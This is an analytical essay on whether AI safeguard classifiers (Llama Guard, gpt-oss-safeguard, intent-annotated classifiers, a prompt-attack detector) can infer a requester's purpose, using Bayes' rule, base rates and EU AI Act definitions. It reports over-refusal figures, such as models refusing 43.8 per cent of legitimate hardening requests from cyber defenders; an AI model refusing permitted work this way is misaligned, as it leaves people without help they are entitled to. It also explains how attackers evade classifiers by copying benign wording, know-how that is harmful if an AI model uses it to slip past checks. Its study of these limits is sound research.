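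In these cases, the model can miss a purpose because it is hidden or because it has not yet formed. The double-dealing tester, the burglar biding their time and the person behind the agent all have purposes that the model cannot observe. Better evidence could in principle reveal them, as hard braking reveals how slippery a road is. The curious viewer had no harmful purpose at the time, so no evidence could have revealed one. The sceptic's second premise, that nothing the system observes reveals a requester's purpose, is about hidden purposes. When the purpose has not yet formed, a developer can only estimate how people tend to use such answers later, or limit what the answers contain. An error rate for those cases has to be measured against later use, because correctly labelling the viewer's purpose would not have prevented the break-in.

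### "Intended purpose" in the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act also relies on a notion of purpose, but the purpose is the provider's. The European Commission's *Article 3* page gives the Act's definition of "intended purpose": "the use for which an AI system is intended by the provider", as specified in the provider's instructions, sales materials and technical documentation. The provider is the organisation that develops the system, or has it developed, and puts it on the market. The Act calls other predictable uses "reasonably foreseeable misuse", and a burglar's plans could be relevant only under that heading.

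An intended purpose in this sense is neither hidden nor unformed. The provider writes it down before the first user arrives, much as a car manufacturer specifies designated highways. It also binds others, since organisations that use a high-risk system must keep to the use that the provider intended, as *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act* (2026) notes. ("High-risk" is the Act's category for uses such as recruitment, which carry extra obligations.)

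The idea of an intended purpose fits chatbots poorly. *Operationalising the Definition of General Purpose AI Systems* (2023) observed, while the Act was still a draft, that such systems lack a particular intended purpose. *Mind The Gap* makes a similar criticism about agents, calling the reliance on a static purpose the Act's "foundational flaw". The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), which are not binding, address the problem by treating high-risk uses as part of the intended purpose if a provider presents its system as broadly applicable and does not consistently exclude those uses. An exclusion in the terms of service is not enough if the marketing promotes the excluded use.

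The law firm DLA Piper (2026) argues instead that, under the Act, the user of a general-purpose system defines its intended purpose, because the user determines the specific use. This is hard to reconcile with a definition that names the provider. The firm's practical conclusion has better support, since the Commission's draft also states that anyone who changes a system's intended purpose so that it becomes high-risk may take on a provider's obligations. The high-risk rules do not apply yet, and the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, gives start dates of December 2027 and August 2028.

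Since 2 December 2026, however, one provision of the Act has used both kinds of purpose. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) added a ban on AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. Deployers, meaning people or organisations that use a system other than for private, non-professional activity, break the ban only if they use the system for the purpose of generating such material. Those who put a system on the market break the ban if generating the material is the system's intended purpose. They also break it if the system's design makes this a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome and they lack reasonable and adequate safeguards. A provider can apply this second test without knowing what any particular user wants, as long as it knows what people can readily get its system to do.

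## Why the wording of a request does not settle its purpose

A developer who makes each user's purpose a domain attribute has to estimate it for each request, and the first evidence available is the wording. The sceptic's second premise was that nothing the system observes reveals a requester's purpose. Wording is evidence against this premise only to the extent that people with harmful purposes write differently from everyone else.

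People with different purposes sometimes word a request identically. Campbell, Kale and colleagues (2026), in *Defensive Refusal Bias*, studied 2,390 requests from the National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, where student teams protect live computer systems from professional attackers. One of their examples is "how does this persistence mechanism work?", which either a defender or an attacker may ask to learn how malicious software stays on a machine.

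Statisticians call a hidden quantity identifiable if enough observable data would determine it. This requires different values of the quantity to produce different probability distributions of the data, because more data of the same kind cannot distinguish two values that produce the same distribution. Data may also narrow a quantity to a range without determining its exact value, as data from gentle braking do for road friction.

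### Bayes' rule for a single request

Let Z be the requester's purpose, either malicious (m) or benign (b), and let X be the text that the developer observes. P(m) is the base rate, the share of all requests of this kind that people make for a harmful purpose. P(x | m) is the probability that a malicious requester sends the particular text x, and P(x | b) is the same probability for a benign one. The developer wants P(m | x), the probability that the requester is malicious given the text. Bayes' rule gives this and its counterpart:

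P(m | x) = P(m) × P(x | m) / P(x)

P(b | x) = P(b) × P(x | b) / P(x)

Dividing the first line by the second removes P(x):

P(m | x) / P(b | x) = [P(m) / P(b)] × [P(x | m) / P(x | b)]

The left side is the posterior odds, meaning the odds of malice after reading the text. The first bracket is the prior odds, which depend only on the base rate. The second is the likelihood ratio, the only term that depends on the wording. If the same proportion of each group sends the text, the ratio is 1 and reading the request does not change the odds.

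To be certain of a request's purpose, one must rule out every other purpose. *Who Wrote This?* (Schnell, 2026) applies the same rule to software that tries to tell whether a person or a machine wrote an essay. One can be sure of the source only if the other source could not have produced the text, which Schnell considers an audacious assumption about ordinary prose. The assumption is equally audacious for requests, since even a question about a lock that mentions that the owners are away until Sunday could come from a house-sitter who has lost the key.

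### One malicious asker in a thousand

In a hypothetical example, a developer receives a million requests of one kind, and one in 1,000 comes from a malicious user. A safeguard classifier catches 95 per cent of the malicious requests and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the rest, so it flags 950 malicious requests and 9,990 benign ones. Of these 10,940 flagged requests, about 8.7 per cent are malicious. A flagged request is almost 90 times as likely to be malicious as the average request, but more than ten legitimate requests are flagged for every malicious one.

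The share of flags that are correct depends heavily on the base rate. It would be about 49 per cent if one asker in 100 were malicious, but less than 1 per cent if one in 10,000 were. Schnell finds a similar effect for an imaginary detector that correctly classifies about 95 per cent of both human and machine-written essays. When 1 per cent of essays are machine-written, only about 16 per cent of the flagged ones are, but when half of all essays are machine-written, 95 per cent of the flagged ones are. If one asker in 1,000 is malicious, a flag has even odds of being correct only if malicious requests are 999 times as likely to be flagged as benign ones. A classifier that catches 95 per cent of malicious requests could then flag no more than about one benign request in 1,000.

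Some deployed classifiers flag less than 1 per cent of traffic. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) tested its system on a random sample of 5,000 conversations from Claude.ai, the chatbot service of the developer Anthropic, and reports that refusals rose by 0.38 percentage points. If that were the false-positive rate in the example, about 20 per cent of flags would be correct. Some of the added refusals may have been justified, so the actual false-positive rate could be lower. When Anthropic launched a later model, Claude Fable 5, it said that the safeguards triggered in less than 5 per cent of sessions on average and sometimes caught harmless requests. If the rate were 5 per cent and one session in 1,000 were malicious, at most 2 per cent of the triggered sessions would be malicious, even if the safeguards caught every malicious session.

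Experiments on a related problem show that a detector can usually rank attacks above normal activity and still raise mostly false alerts when attacks are rare. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) examines software for detecting when an attacker has taken control of an AI agent. Given a random hijacked run and a random normal run, one detector ranks the hijacked run as more suspicious about 88 per cent of the time. At a setting meant to catch 80 per cent of attacks, it raised 12.2 false alerts for every true one when 2 per cent of runs were under attack. With 0.1 per cent under attack, only about 0.4 per cent of its alerts would be true. The share of true alerts also depended on how difficult the harmless runs were to classify. With 2 per cent of runs under attack, it was 11.7 per cent when all the harmless runs were easy cases and 3.9 per cent when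 all were hard ones. A developer whose users include many penetration testers and malware analysts can expect a share closer to 3.9 per cent.

The 8.7 per cent in the illustrative example is an average over every text that the classifier flags. Suppose that two in every 1,000 people in each group send the question about the persistence mechanism. Two of those requests are then malicious and 1,998 are benign, so the malicious share is 0.1 per cent, the same as the base rate. A classifier that sees only the text must treat all 2,000 alike, so flagging them leaves the share at 0.1 per cent. A developer who can read the question should use that figure instead of 8.7 per cent.

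Researchers can easily construct requests whose wording fits both a benign and a malicious purpose. *Let Them Down Easy!* (2025) paired queries with a benign and a malicious scenario. In one malicious scenario, the user wants to recover deleted messages from somebody else's phone to expose private conversations. Someone who had accidentally deleted their own messages could make the same request.

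### A limit on every classifier

How good could a classifier be if its builders had unlimited data and skill? Suppose that requests about a flaw in server software come in only three wordings, and that one asker in 1,000 is malicious. The figures are again illustrative.

| Wording | Share of malicious requests | Share of benign requests | Malicious share of those who send it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asks for help breaking into a named company's server | 50% | 1% | 4.8% |
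| Asks how the flaw works | 40% | 40% | 0.1% |
| Asks how to install the patch | 10% | 59% | 0.02% |

A classifier that flags only the first wording catches 50 per cent of malicious requests and flags 1 per cent of benign ones, a difference of 49 percentage points. If it also flags the second wording, it catches 90 per cent of malicious requests but flags 41 per cent of benign ones, so the difference is still 49 points. No other choice of which wordings to flag gives a larger difference.

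The 49 points are the total variation distance between the two groups' distributions of text. To calculate it, take the difference between the two shares for each text, ignore the sign, add the differences up and halve the sum:

TV = ½ Σ |P(x | m) − P(x | b)|

Here that is half of 49 + 0 + 49 points. The general limit is:

true-positive rate − false-positive rate ≤ TV

A classifier's true-positive rate is the sum of P(x | m) over the texts it flags, and its false-positive rate is the sum of P(x | b) over the same texts. Each flagged text therefore adds P(x | m) − P(x | b) to the difference between the rates. This difference is largest, and equals the total variation distance (TV), when the classifier flags every text that malicious requesters send more often and no text that benign requesters send more often. Flagging some texts at random cannot increase it further. *AI Detectors Fail Diverse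 Student Populations* (2026) gives the same bound for detectors of machine-written essays, and *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* (2023) states it in terms of errors, with the rates of false positives and misses adding up to at least 1 − TV.

The limit depends on how the two groups write, not on the algorithm. The distance is 1 if their texts never overlap, which makes a perfect classifier possible, and 0 if they write identically, in which case every classifier flags equal shares of both groups. The classifier that caught 95 per cent and wrongly flagged 1 per cent was therefore a generous assumption, because it requires a distance of at least 0.94. Malicious users can also reduce the distance by copying the wording of benign ones, much as *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?* (2023) warned that machines could imitate human writing.

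Benign requesters also differ from one another, so a developer cannot look up a single distance that applies to all of them. Campbell and colleagues studied cyber defence requests that all came from legitimate defenders. Three models from 2024 still refused, deflected or gave only generic help in 12.2 per cent of cases. The rate was 30.5 per cent when the request contained words such as "exploit" or "payload" and 11.2 per cent when it did not. The models refused 43.8 per cent of requests about hardening a system and none of those about reading logs. A false-positive rate averaged over all users would hide this variation, because most people never ask how to harden a server.

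Schnell describes a similar failure in essay detectors. In a 2023 experiment, Liang and colleagues ran 91 English essays by non-native speakers through seven detectors, which on average labelled 61.3 per cent of them machine-written. After ChatGPT enriched the essays' vocabulary, the figure fell to 11.6 per cent. The detectors relied partly on how predictable the wording was, and second-language writers and machines both tend to write predictably. Similarly, defenders and attackers share a vocabulary.

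Test sets can make malicious and benign requests look more different than they are. *OpenSafeIntent* (2026) points out that if researchers collect the two kinds of prompts separately, the malicious ones may be more specific or more technical, so a model may seem to respond to intent when it is responding to those differences. The paper's own test holds the underlying task, the type of harm and the level of detail constant, and varies only the intent that the prompt expresses. This removes one source of error, but the prompts still express their intent in words, which real users with harmful purposes need not do.

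More text from the same person can raise the limit. According to *AI Detectors Fail Diverse Student Populations*, reliable detection requires on the order of 1/δ² independent samples when the distance for a single sample is δ, or about 100 samples for a distance of 0.1. But the samples must all come from the same source. If a burglar uses a chatbot mainly for recipes and tax questions, most of his messages are not samples of how burglars ask about locks.

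### Where the base rate would come from

Every probability so far has started from an assumed base rate. A developer with a billion logged requests might expect to be able to calculate the real one. The log, however, mixes the two groups:

P(x) = P(m) × P(x | m) + P(b) × P(x | b)

The developer's log records the wording of requests but not the intent behind them. Without further assumptions, it is compatible with any base rate of malicious users from zero to 100 per cent. For example, benign users could have written every request in it. A longer log of the same kind would not rule this out, so the base rate is not identifiable.

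A sample of confirmed malicious requests, perhaps from the developer's own investigations, can set an upper limit on the share of malicious requests in the log but cannot determine that share. Suppose that 40 per cent of the confirmed cases use openly harmful wording and the rest use neutral wording, while only 1 per cent of all requests in the log use openly harmful wording. If benign people never use such wording, malicious requests make up 2.5 per cent of the log, because 40 per cent of 2.5 is 1. This is the upper limit, and any lower share is also possible. If the share is 1 per cent, malicious requests with openly harmful wording make up 0.4 per cent of the log, and similarly worded requests from benign novelists and software testers make up the other 0.6 per cent. If the share is zero, all the openly harmful wording comes from benign people.

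Researchers who study learning from "positive and unlabelled" data know this problem well. *Rethinking Class-Prior Estimation for Positive-Unlabeled Learning* (2020) gives the general construction, which moves some positive cases into the unknown group without changing the combined data. The survey *Learning from positive and unlabeled data* (2018) notes that labelled positives may be few because positives are rare or because people seldom label them. Likewise, a developer who has confirmed few abusers may have few or may be missing most of them.

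An extra assumption can narrow the possible answers to one. The survey lists several such assumptions, including that some recognisable kind of example is always positive. If all openly harmful requests came from malicious people, the answer above would be 2.5 per cent. *Estimating the class prior and posterior from noisy positives and unlabeled data* (2016) instead prefers the answer that makes the two groups as different as possible, which here is also 2.5 per cent. Many other answers fit equally well, and this one will be too high if even a few benign people write alarming things. *Mixture Proportion Estimation and PU Learning* (2021) adds that even when an assumption makes the share identifiable, estimates may converge on it arbitrarily slowly in the worst case.

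A developer could also work backwards from the classifier. If its error rates are known, then:

base rate = (share flagged − false-positive rate) / (true-positive rate − false-positive rate)

In the 1-in-1,000 example, the classifier flagged 1.094 per cent of requests, and the formula returns the correct share of malicious requests, 0.1 per cent. But if the developer believed the false-positive rate was 0.9 per cent when it was really 1 per cent, the estimate would double to about 0.2 per cent, and if the developer believed it was 1.1 per cent, the estimate would be negative. When malicious requests are this rare, a small error in the assumed false-positive rate can shift the estimate by as much as the true share.

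A developer could estimate the share of malicious requests from a random sample in which somebody established each request's purpose by means other than its wording. If one request in 1,000 were malicious, the developer would have to investigate about 100,000 to find 100 malicious ones, which would give a standard error of roughly a tenth of the estimate. The malicious requesters would also have strong reason to lie to the investigators.

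Published enforcement figures do not show how many requests have a harmful purpose. Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts between January and June 2026. It received 398,000 appeals and overturned 42,000 bans. These figures count accounts instead of requests, and Anthropic also bans accounts for breaches unrelated to harmful purposes, such as using the service from an unsupported region. Published investigations are not a random sample either. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) presents its case studies as the company's most notable and novel cases and says that they are not typical misuse.

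### Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem

A well-known result in AI safety research seems to support the sceptic more strongly. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, consider methods for inferring what people want from what they do. They describe a person by a reward function R, which encodes preferences, and a planner p, which turns those preferences into the observed behaviour p(R) and contains all the person's biases and mistakes.

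Their first theorem is that for any behaviour and any reward function, some planner produces that behaviour from that reward function. The proof chooses a planner that ignores the reward function and always outputs the behaviour. Somebody who picks a lock and leaves with the jewellery may want jewellery and plan well, but the behaviour is also consistent with wanting to leave the house undisturbed and planning very badly.

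Armstrong and Mindermann find that an observer cannot identify a person's preferences by choosing the simplest explanation of their behavior, even if the second explanation seems absurdly complicated. They measure complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes an explanation. Reversing both the preferences and the planner gives an opposite explanation of about the same length. Certain degenerate explanations, such as a person with no preferences who just behaves that way, are close to the shortest possible. They also conjecture, with qualitative support, that the explanation most people would accept is longer than these. They conclude that the observer must add "normative assumptions" about what people want or how they reason, which observation alone cannot supply.

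The parallel is closest for the base rate, the share of requesters who are malicious. Here too, we observe only the logged requests, which depend on both this hidden share and the unknown ways that malicious and other requesters write. If nothing constrains how each group writes, any share fits the log. The remedy is also similar, since estimating the share requires an assumption about how the groups write, for instance that only malicious people write certain sentences.

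The parallel is looser for the apprentice and the burglar who ask about the same lock. Armstrong and Mindermann grant their observer perfect knowledge of how a person acts in every situation, but the observer still cannot infer the person's preferences without knowing how rational the person is. The apprentice and the burglar may both be perfectly rational. The developer cannot tell them apart because it sees only one sentence from each, and anyone who watched what they did next could soon distinguish them. Armstrong and Mindermann separate their problem from this more ordinary ambiguity, which an observer can resolve by watching an agent in enough different environments.

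They also note that people routinely judge one another's preferences and often agree, which they attribute to shared assumptions. A court relies on such assumptions when it infers from a crowbar and stolen jewellery that a defendant intended to steal. The theorem therefore adds little to the sceptic's case about a single request, since it does not show that purposes are unknowable in practice, and Bayes' rule already shows that one sentence can leave a purpose open.

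### Undisguised requests

A critic could reasonably object that the persistence question is a special case and that wording is usually quite informative, because some people who want to do harm say so. The table of three wordings supports this. Flagging only the openly harmful requests catches half of the malicious ones and also flags 1 per cent of the benign ones. The probability of malice is 4.8 per cent for a flagged request, compared with 0.1 per cent for requests overall. Wording is therefore a useful filter for developers, even though it is sometimes uninformative.

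The objection is correct about groups of requests. If the shares in the table hold, the developer can expect about 500 malicious requests among every 10,490 flagged. That is enough to plan how many investigators to hire and, if the groups keep writing as they did, to compare two classifiers.

None of this helps with someone who asks only how the flaw works. The classifier separates the groups on average because they use the first and third wordings at different rates, but this person used the second. Better detection of break-in requests would improve the average without changing the odds for this person. The two shares don't have to be exactly equal. If malicious people were three times as likely as benign people to ask how the flaw works, the probability of malice would be about 0.3 per cent, and 997 of every 1,000 askers would still be legitimate. OpenAI's *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*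 (2025) allows for such cases in its grading instructions, which let the model that grades user intent answer "definitely benign", "definitely malicious" or "unclear". One example of unclear intent is a request for code to recover the user's own account, which could also be used to break into other people's accounts.

Average figures may also overstate how much harm a filter prevents. In Anthropic's account of biological misuse, actors who are openly malicious are often not very sophisticated, while more capable actors make their requests look beneficial. The company concludes that it cannot reliably identify a user's intent in highly technical dual-use areas. If so, a filter that catches half of malicious requests may be catching the less dangerous half.

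In biology, Anthropic restricted shared wording for everyone. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that the model launched with almost all biology queries diverted to a less capable model. A revised classifier reduced these diversions by about 85 per cent in testing. It still diverts requests that the company considers dual-use and, as a safety margin, some that are very likely benign. In terms of the table, Anthropic chose to flag the second wording because of the possible scale of the harm, a decision that does not require believing that any particular sender is malicious.

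In one case from Anthropic's collection, a self-described procurement manager at a Moscow design bureau used Claude to obtain goods with civilian and military uses, probably for Russian government and defence customers. The requests for quotations, tender documents and supplier searches seemed "individually mundane", and a legitimate buyer might have sent any of them. Most of the requests did not reveal their purpose, but the same user also had Claude help write briefings that explicitly described the work as a way around European trade controls.

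## What Llama Guard and other safeguard classifiers infer

A safeguard classifier checking the Moscow procurement manager's messages one at a time might well have passed the supplier searches and flagged the briefings on getting around trade controls. Both labels would be defensible under a policy against helping with crime, even though one person sent all the messages for one purpose. Whether such labels are evidence about purpose depends on what the classifier's developers trained it to predict. Meta described this in some detail for Llama Guard, an early example.

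### A conversation goes through Llama Guard

Meta released Llama Guard in December 2023 and has since replaced it, but later versions keep much of the design. In *Llama Guard*, Inan, Upasani and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, a general language model. That is, they trained it further on a narrower task, which was to classify conversations instead of taking part in them.

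The classifier receives one text with four parts. The first gives the task, which is to check either the user's messages or the assistant's. The second is the policy, a numbered list of categories with descriptions. The third is the conversation, and the fourth specifies the answer format. The classifier then writes "safe" or "unsafe", and after "unsafe" it adds the codes of the violated categories. In Meta's illustration, a user asks how to buy a tiger in America and the assistant suggests stealing one from a zoo. The classifier labels the user's message safe and the assistant's unsafe, under the code for criminal planning.

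Developers can also get a score between 0 and 1. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and gives every possible next token a probability. "Safe" and "unsafe" are single tokens, so developers can use the probability that the first token is "unsafe" as the score and flag whatever exceeds a chosen threshold.

It is easy to mistake this score for the probability that the user is malicious, which the previous section wrote as P(m | x). The model learned from labels that people had given to texts, so at best its score estimates

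P(label = unsafe | x)

If the score is well calibrated, 0.9 means that Meta's annotators would have called about 90 per cent of such texts unsafe.

Those annotators were Meta's in-house red team, staff who attack the company's models to find weaknesses. Inan and colleagues took the opening prompts from conversations that Anthropic had collected for research on harmlessness, and had a Llama model write new answers, some cooperative and some refusing. The red team then labelled each prompt and each answer separately as safe or unsafe and assigned each a category. This produced 13,997 labelled pairs. The team judged 7,228 of the prompts safe and put 3,915 under criminal planning, but only 89 under suicide and self-harm. None of the four labels on each pair records who typed the prompt or why.

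### "Could help people plan"

The policy shows what the red team was judging. The category for violence and hate includes "statements that encourage or could help people plan or engage in violence". The criminal planning category uses nearly the same wording for specific crimes such as arson, kidnapping and theft. "People" here means anyone who might use the statement. An annotator therefore has to label instructions for opening a door lock by whether they could help a thief, regardless of whether a locksmith's apprentice or a burglar asked for them. This is a reasonable rule for moderating content, since instructions can be useful to thieves even if no thief has read them yet.

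One category, self-harm, does depend on the user's state of mind. If users express or imply an intent to harm themselves, the policy counts even an entirely supportive response as inappropriate unless it links to suitable health resources. The same supportive response could therefore be acceptable for one user and a violation for another. But this rule covers only intent that appears in the conversation. People who want support may disclose an intent to harm themselves, whereas someone planning a burglary has little reason to mention it.

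Llama Guard's training shows that its labels depend on the policy. Inan and colleagues wanted the model to apply only the categories it was given, so that other developers could shorten or replace the list. In some training examples, they deleted random categories that the text did not violate and kept the label. In others, they deleted every category that the text did violate and changed the label to "safe". A request for help with planning a burglary could therefore be labeled unsafe under the full policy and safe under a policy without criminal planning. The writer's purpose was the same in both cases, so a label for that purpose would not have changed.

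Llama Guard learned this task well. Inan and colleagues held back a quarter of the labelled data for testing and measured the area under the precision-recall curve, which summarises, across all thresholds, what share of a classifier's flags are correct and what share of unsafe texts it catches. Llama Guard scored 0.945 on prompts, where 1 is perfect. This score measures how well the model reproduces one team's labels on prompts from one pool. On ToxicChat, a set of real conversations that other annotators had labelled under a different definition, it scored 0.626, still above the 0.588 and 0.532 of the two commercial tools in the comparison. The change of definition may explain only part of the drop, because the conversations also differed.

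### Newer classifiers and changeable policies

According to OpenRouter's *LlamaGuard 2 8B*, Llama Guard 2 used a newer 8-billion-parameter model to produce the same kind of output. Llama Guard 3 adopted hazard categories from the industry consortium MLCommons. Microsoft Azure's *Llama Guard 3 8B* confirms that the score still comes from the first token. Llama Guard 4, from April 2025, also classifies images.

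NVIDIA's *Llama-Guard-4-12B Overview* lists the classifier's 14 categories, which now include defamation, privacy, intellectual property and false information about elections. The crime categories cover "Responses that enable, encourage, or endorse" the relevant crimes. All 14 descriptions begin with the word "Responses", although developers can also use the classifier on prompts. A prompt presumably falls into a category if a compliant answer would break the policy. The description that comes closest to mentioning purpose is the one for code interpreters, the tools a model uses to run programs. It covers responses that "seek to abuse" these tools, which attributes an aim to the response and doesn't mention the user. In Meta's tests on English answers, the classifier caught 69 per cent of violations and wrongly flagged 11 per cent of acceptable answers.

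Developers can give Llama Guard a new policy, but Meta trained it mainly on Meta's own. In October 2025 OpenAI went further with gpt-oss-safeguard, two open-weight models that take a policy and a text together, reason about them in writing and then give a conclusion. A developer can revise the policy without retraining the models. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) contrasts them with conventional classifiers, which learn from thousands of labelled examples and never receive the policy behind the labels. In March 2026 OpenAI added ready-made policies for protecting teenagers, written as prompts for the same models (*Helping developers build safer AI experiences for teens*, 2026).

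A developer could write a policy about purpose, such as one that tells the model to flag a message if its author intends to enter somebody else's house. The model would return a verdict, but the policy adds no information about the author. Given only the question about the lock, the model would have to guess, and its written reasoning could make the guess look better founded than it is. OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) warns that this reasoning can contain invented content, including policy language that the developer never supplied.

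Human judgment remains the standard here too. OpenAI developed the method for an internal tool, which it trained by rewarding agreement with human experts' correct judgments. To test the models, OpenAI gave them several policies at once and counted a text as correctly classified only if every verdict matched its "golden set labels". By this strict measure, the larger gpt-oss-safeguard model classified 46.3 per cent of texts correctly and the internal tool 52.2 per cent.

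### Writing the intent down

All these classifiers can label text without stating what the user wants. *Paved with True Intents* (Ferrao, Müller-Hof and colleagues, 2026) argues that a classifier does better if it states the user's intent first. The paper introduces AIMS, a dataset for training such classifiers, in which people wrote the user's intent for each prompt and then judged whether the prompt was harmful.

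To build AIMS, the researchers chose prompts that were hard to classify. They trained three small classifiers and selected English prompts from WildGuardMix, an existing collection of labelled prompts, to which the classifiers gave an average probability of harm between 0.35 and 0.65. WildGuardMix labels 70.1 per cent of the selected prompts as adversarial, which typically means that the writer has disguised the request, for example as role-play. Six university students divided the prompts, with some overlap. For each prompt, they wrote a sentence about the intent and rated the harm on a four-point scale. Half of the annotations took less than a minute each. After filtering, AIMS contained 1,724 annotations of 1,275 prompts.

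The students saw only the prompt. Under the guidelines, they were not to assume anything about the user's true motivation that the text did not support. They were to identify what information or output the user was trying to get from the system, which is the requested task in this report's terms. The published examples fit this description. One is "Get a script for a comedy sketch about refugees", which doesn't mention what the sketch is for. For the question about the lock, a student would presumably have written that the user wants to open a door without the key, which is true of both the apprentice and the burglar.

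Recovering the task is still useful because a long story about a wizard may hide a request for a poison. The students could also mark a prompt for removal if it was nonsensical, repeated or too ambiguous to annotate reliably. Ferrao and colleagues removed 222 of 1,946 annotations, mostly for these reasons, so AIMS probably under-represents the people whose aims are hardest to infer.

For 225 prompts there were judgments from more than one student. Ferrao and colleagues reduced the four-point scale to safe or harmful and calculated Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by luck:

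κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed share of pairs that agree and p_e is the share that would agree by chance. Kappa is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, and the students reached 0.55. If both labels were equally common, chance would produce 50 per cent agreement, and a kappa of 0.55 would mean that about 78 per cent of pairs agreed. If there was a right answer, one student must have been wrong in each of the other 22 per cent. The average error rate would then be at least 11 per cent, and higher if students sometimes agreed on the wrong label. Ferrao and colleagues reasonably consider moderate agreement natural for prompts chosen because they are borderline, and many dual-use requests are borderline too.

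The students' labels matched those in WildGuardMix for 72 per cent of the prompts. The students labelled 15.2 per cent harmful that were labelled safe in WildGuardMix, and 12.3 per cent safe that were labelled harmful there. Rereading a prompt on which the labels differ may show which label fits a policy better, but it cannot show why someone wrote the prompt.

Agreement on the written intents needs a different measure. Software can turn each sentence into a list of numbers, or vector, so that sentences with related meanings point in similar directions. The cosine of the angle between two vectors is their similarity score, with a maximum of 1. The students' descriptions of the same prompt had an average similarity of 0.62. Descriptions by Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from 2024, scored 0.50 against the students', so the model matched the students less closely than they matched one another,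 though a current model might close the gap. The measure is also crude, because "get a customer into a locked house" and "get a burglar into a locked house" would probably score as close despite their different intents.

### How much the annotated intents help

Ferrao and colleagues report results as F1, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of flags that are correct) and recall (the share of harmful prompts that the classifier flags). In their simplest comparison, Llama-3.1-8B scored 0.668 on validation data when trained to output only the label, and 0.750 when trained to output the intent and then the label.

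Another comparison measured the effect of the intents separately from that of the new labels. With the same models and training procedure, F1 was 0.800 with WildGuardMix's original labels, 0.811 with the students' labels, and 0.822 with the students' labels and intents. In this experiment, a smaller model learned from reasoning written by a larger one. Including an intent in that reasoning gave the better result in nine of 12 pairings of larger and smaller models.

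The evidence from preference training is weaker. This training teaches a model to favour the students' annotation over a mistaken one. The best run raised the score from 0.792 to 0.812, but when Ferrao and colleagues repeated the procedure with ten sets of mistaken annotations, the average was only 0.795. A second variant averaged 0.786.

Their best classifier came from reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good outputs. One version was rewarded for correct labels in the required format, and the other was also rewarded when a separate model judged its stated intent faithful to the student's. The table compares their F1 scores on five benchmarks with those of three existing models.

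| Model | XSTest | ToxicChat | WildGuardTest | AEGIS 2.0 | OpenAI Moderation | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 4 | 0.836 | 0.441 | 0.738 | 0.705 | 0.736 | 0.691 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | 0.944 | 0.643 | 0.871 | 0.797 | 0.780 | 0.807 |
| GPT-5.4, no special training | 0.920 | 0.676 | 0.880 | 0.809 | 0.791 | 0.815 |
| AIMS, reward for label | 0.904 | 0.685 | 0.871 | 0.833 | 0.798 | 0.818 |
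| AIMS, reward for label and intent | 0.958 | 0.743 | 0.863 | 0.808 | 0.809 | 0.836 |

The reward for intent raised the average by 0.018. Most of this modest gain came from XSTest, which checks for excessive caution, and from ToxicChat, while the score fell on two benchmarks. The 95 per cent confidence intervals of the averages with and without the reward overlap slightly. A second classifier from 2026 also suggests that training on intent helps. *DT-Guard* (2026), trained on reasoning about intent, reached an average F1 of 0.878 across prompts and responses, but on a different selection of tests.

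Scores like these also depend on the policy. OpenAI measured an F1 of 0.793 for gpt-oss-safeguard-120b on ToxicChat, while Ferrao and colleagues measured 0.643. OpenAI used a short policy adapted from its internal ones for the test, which probably accounts for much of the difference. NVIDIA's page on Llama Guard 4 omits rival classifiers because their policies differ from the one Meta trained it on.

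Ferrao and colleagues found that about 30 per cent of the simplest AIMS model's errors persisted under all three of the more elaborate methods. Dual-use requests were prominent among these errors. A classifier could also describe the intent well and still mislabel the prompt. In six cases, two versions of the classifier wrote nearly the same intent for a harmless prompt, but one labelled it harmful.

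### Defensive words as evidence

Some errors come from individual words. *GLiGuard* (2026), which introduces another safeguard classifier, reports that the classifier mistakenly flagged harmless uses of "charge", "punish" and "burn it down". It also attributes a substantial share of the apparent errors it inspected to reference labels that were ambiguous or arguably wrong. Karne (2026), in *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, found that classifiers flag a request less often when its wording is less explicit, even though judges and annotators who read both versions considered the intent unchanged.

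Developers can also build in such a dependence deliberately. *Prompt Attack Detection with LLM-as-a-Judge and Mixture-of-Models* (Le, Goh and Tang, 2026) describes a detector that protects public-service chatbots in Singapore. The detector is a general language model with long instructions for recognising attempts to extract harmful content. Under these instructions, it should disregard fictional and academic framing and not rely on a bare claim that a request is "for research", but it should treat certain words, such as "recognize", "identify", "detect", "mitigate" and "prevent", as signs of a genuine safety purpose. In one of the paper's examples, the detector should flag a request to explain how phishing works but allow one to explain how to identify phishing emails.

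There is a case for this rule, because the word "identify" in the second request changes the task. The answer would probably help the targets of phishing more than the people behind it, and a content policy may rightly treat the two tasks differently. But the word is much weaker evidence of the user's purpose. A teacher preparing a lesson could easily ask how phishing works, and a fraudster might ask how people identify phishing emails to learn which signs to avoid.

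Le and colleagues tested the detector on 929 prompts. The deployed version had an F1 of 0.844, and the best model they tried, GPT-5.1, reached 0.871. They do not report how much these scores depend on the defensive words. They picked the 770 benign prompts by hand from chatbot traffic, while GPT-4o generated the 159 attacks. One published attack is a question about how a community can organise in response to government policies and make its voice heard. A resident could ask the same question in earnest. The test counts it as an attack, apparently because an attack generator wrote it, and there is no user whose purpose anyone could check.

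### Reference labels and verified purposes

Each of these evaluations takes its reference label either from people's reading of a text or from how the text was produced. *OpenSafeIntent* uses the second method, writing the intent into each prompt and giving every dual-use prompt both a plausible good use and a risk of misuse. Nobody sent those prompts for a purpose of their own, so they can't be used to measure how often real users' wording misleads about their intent.

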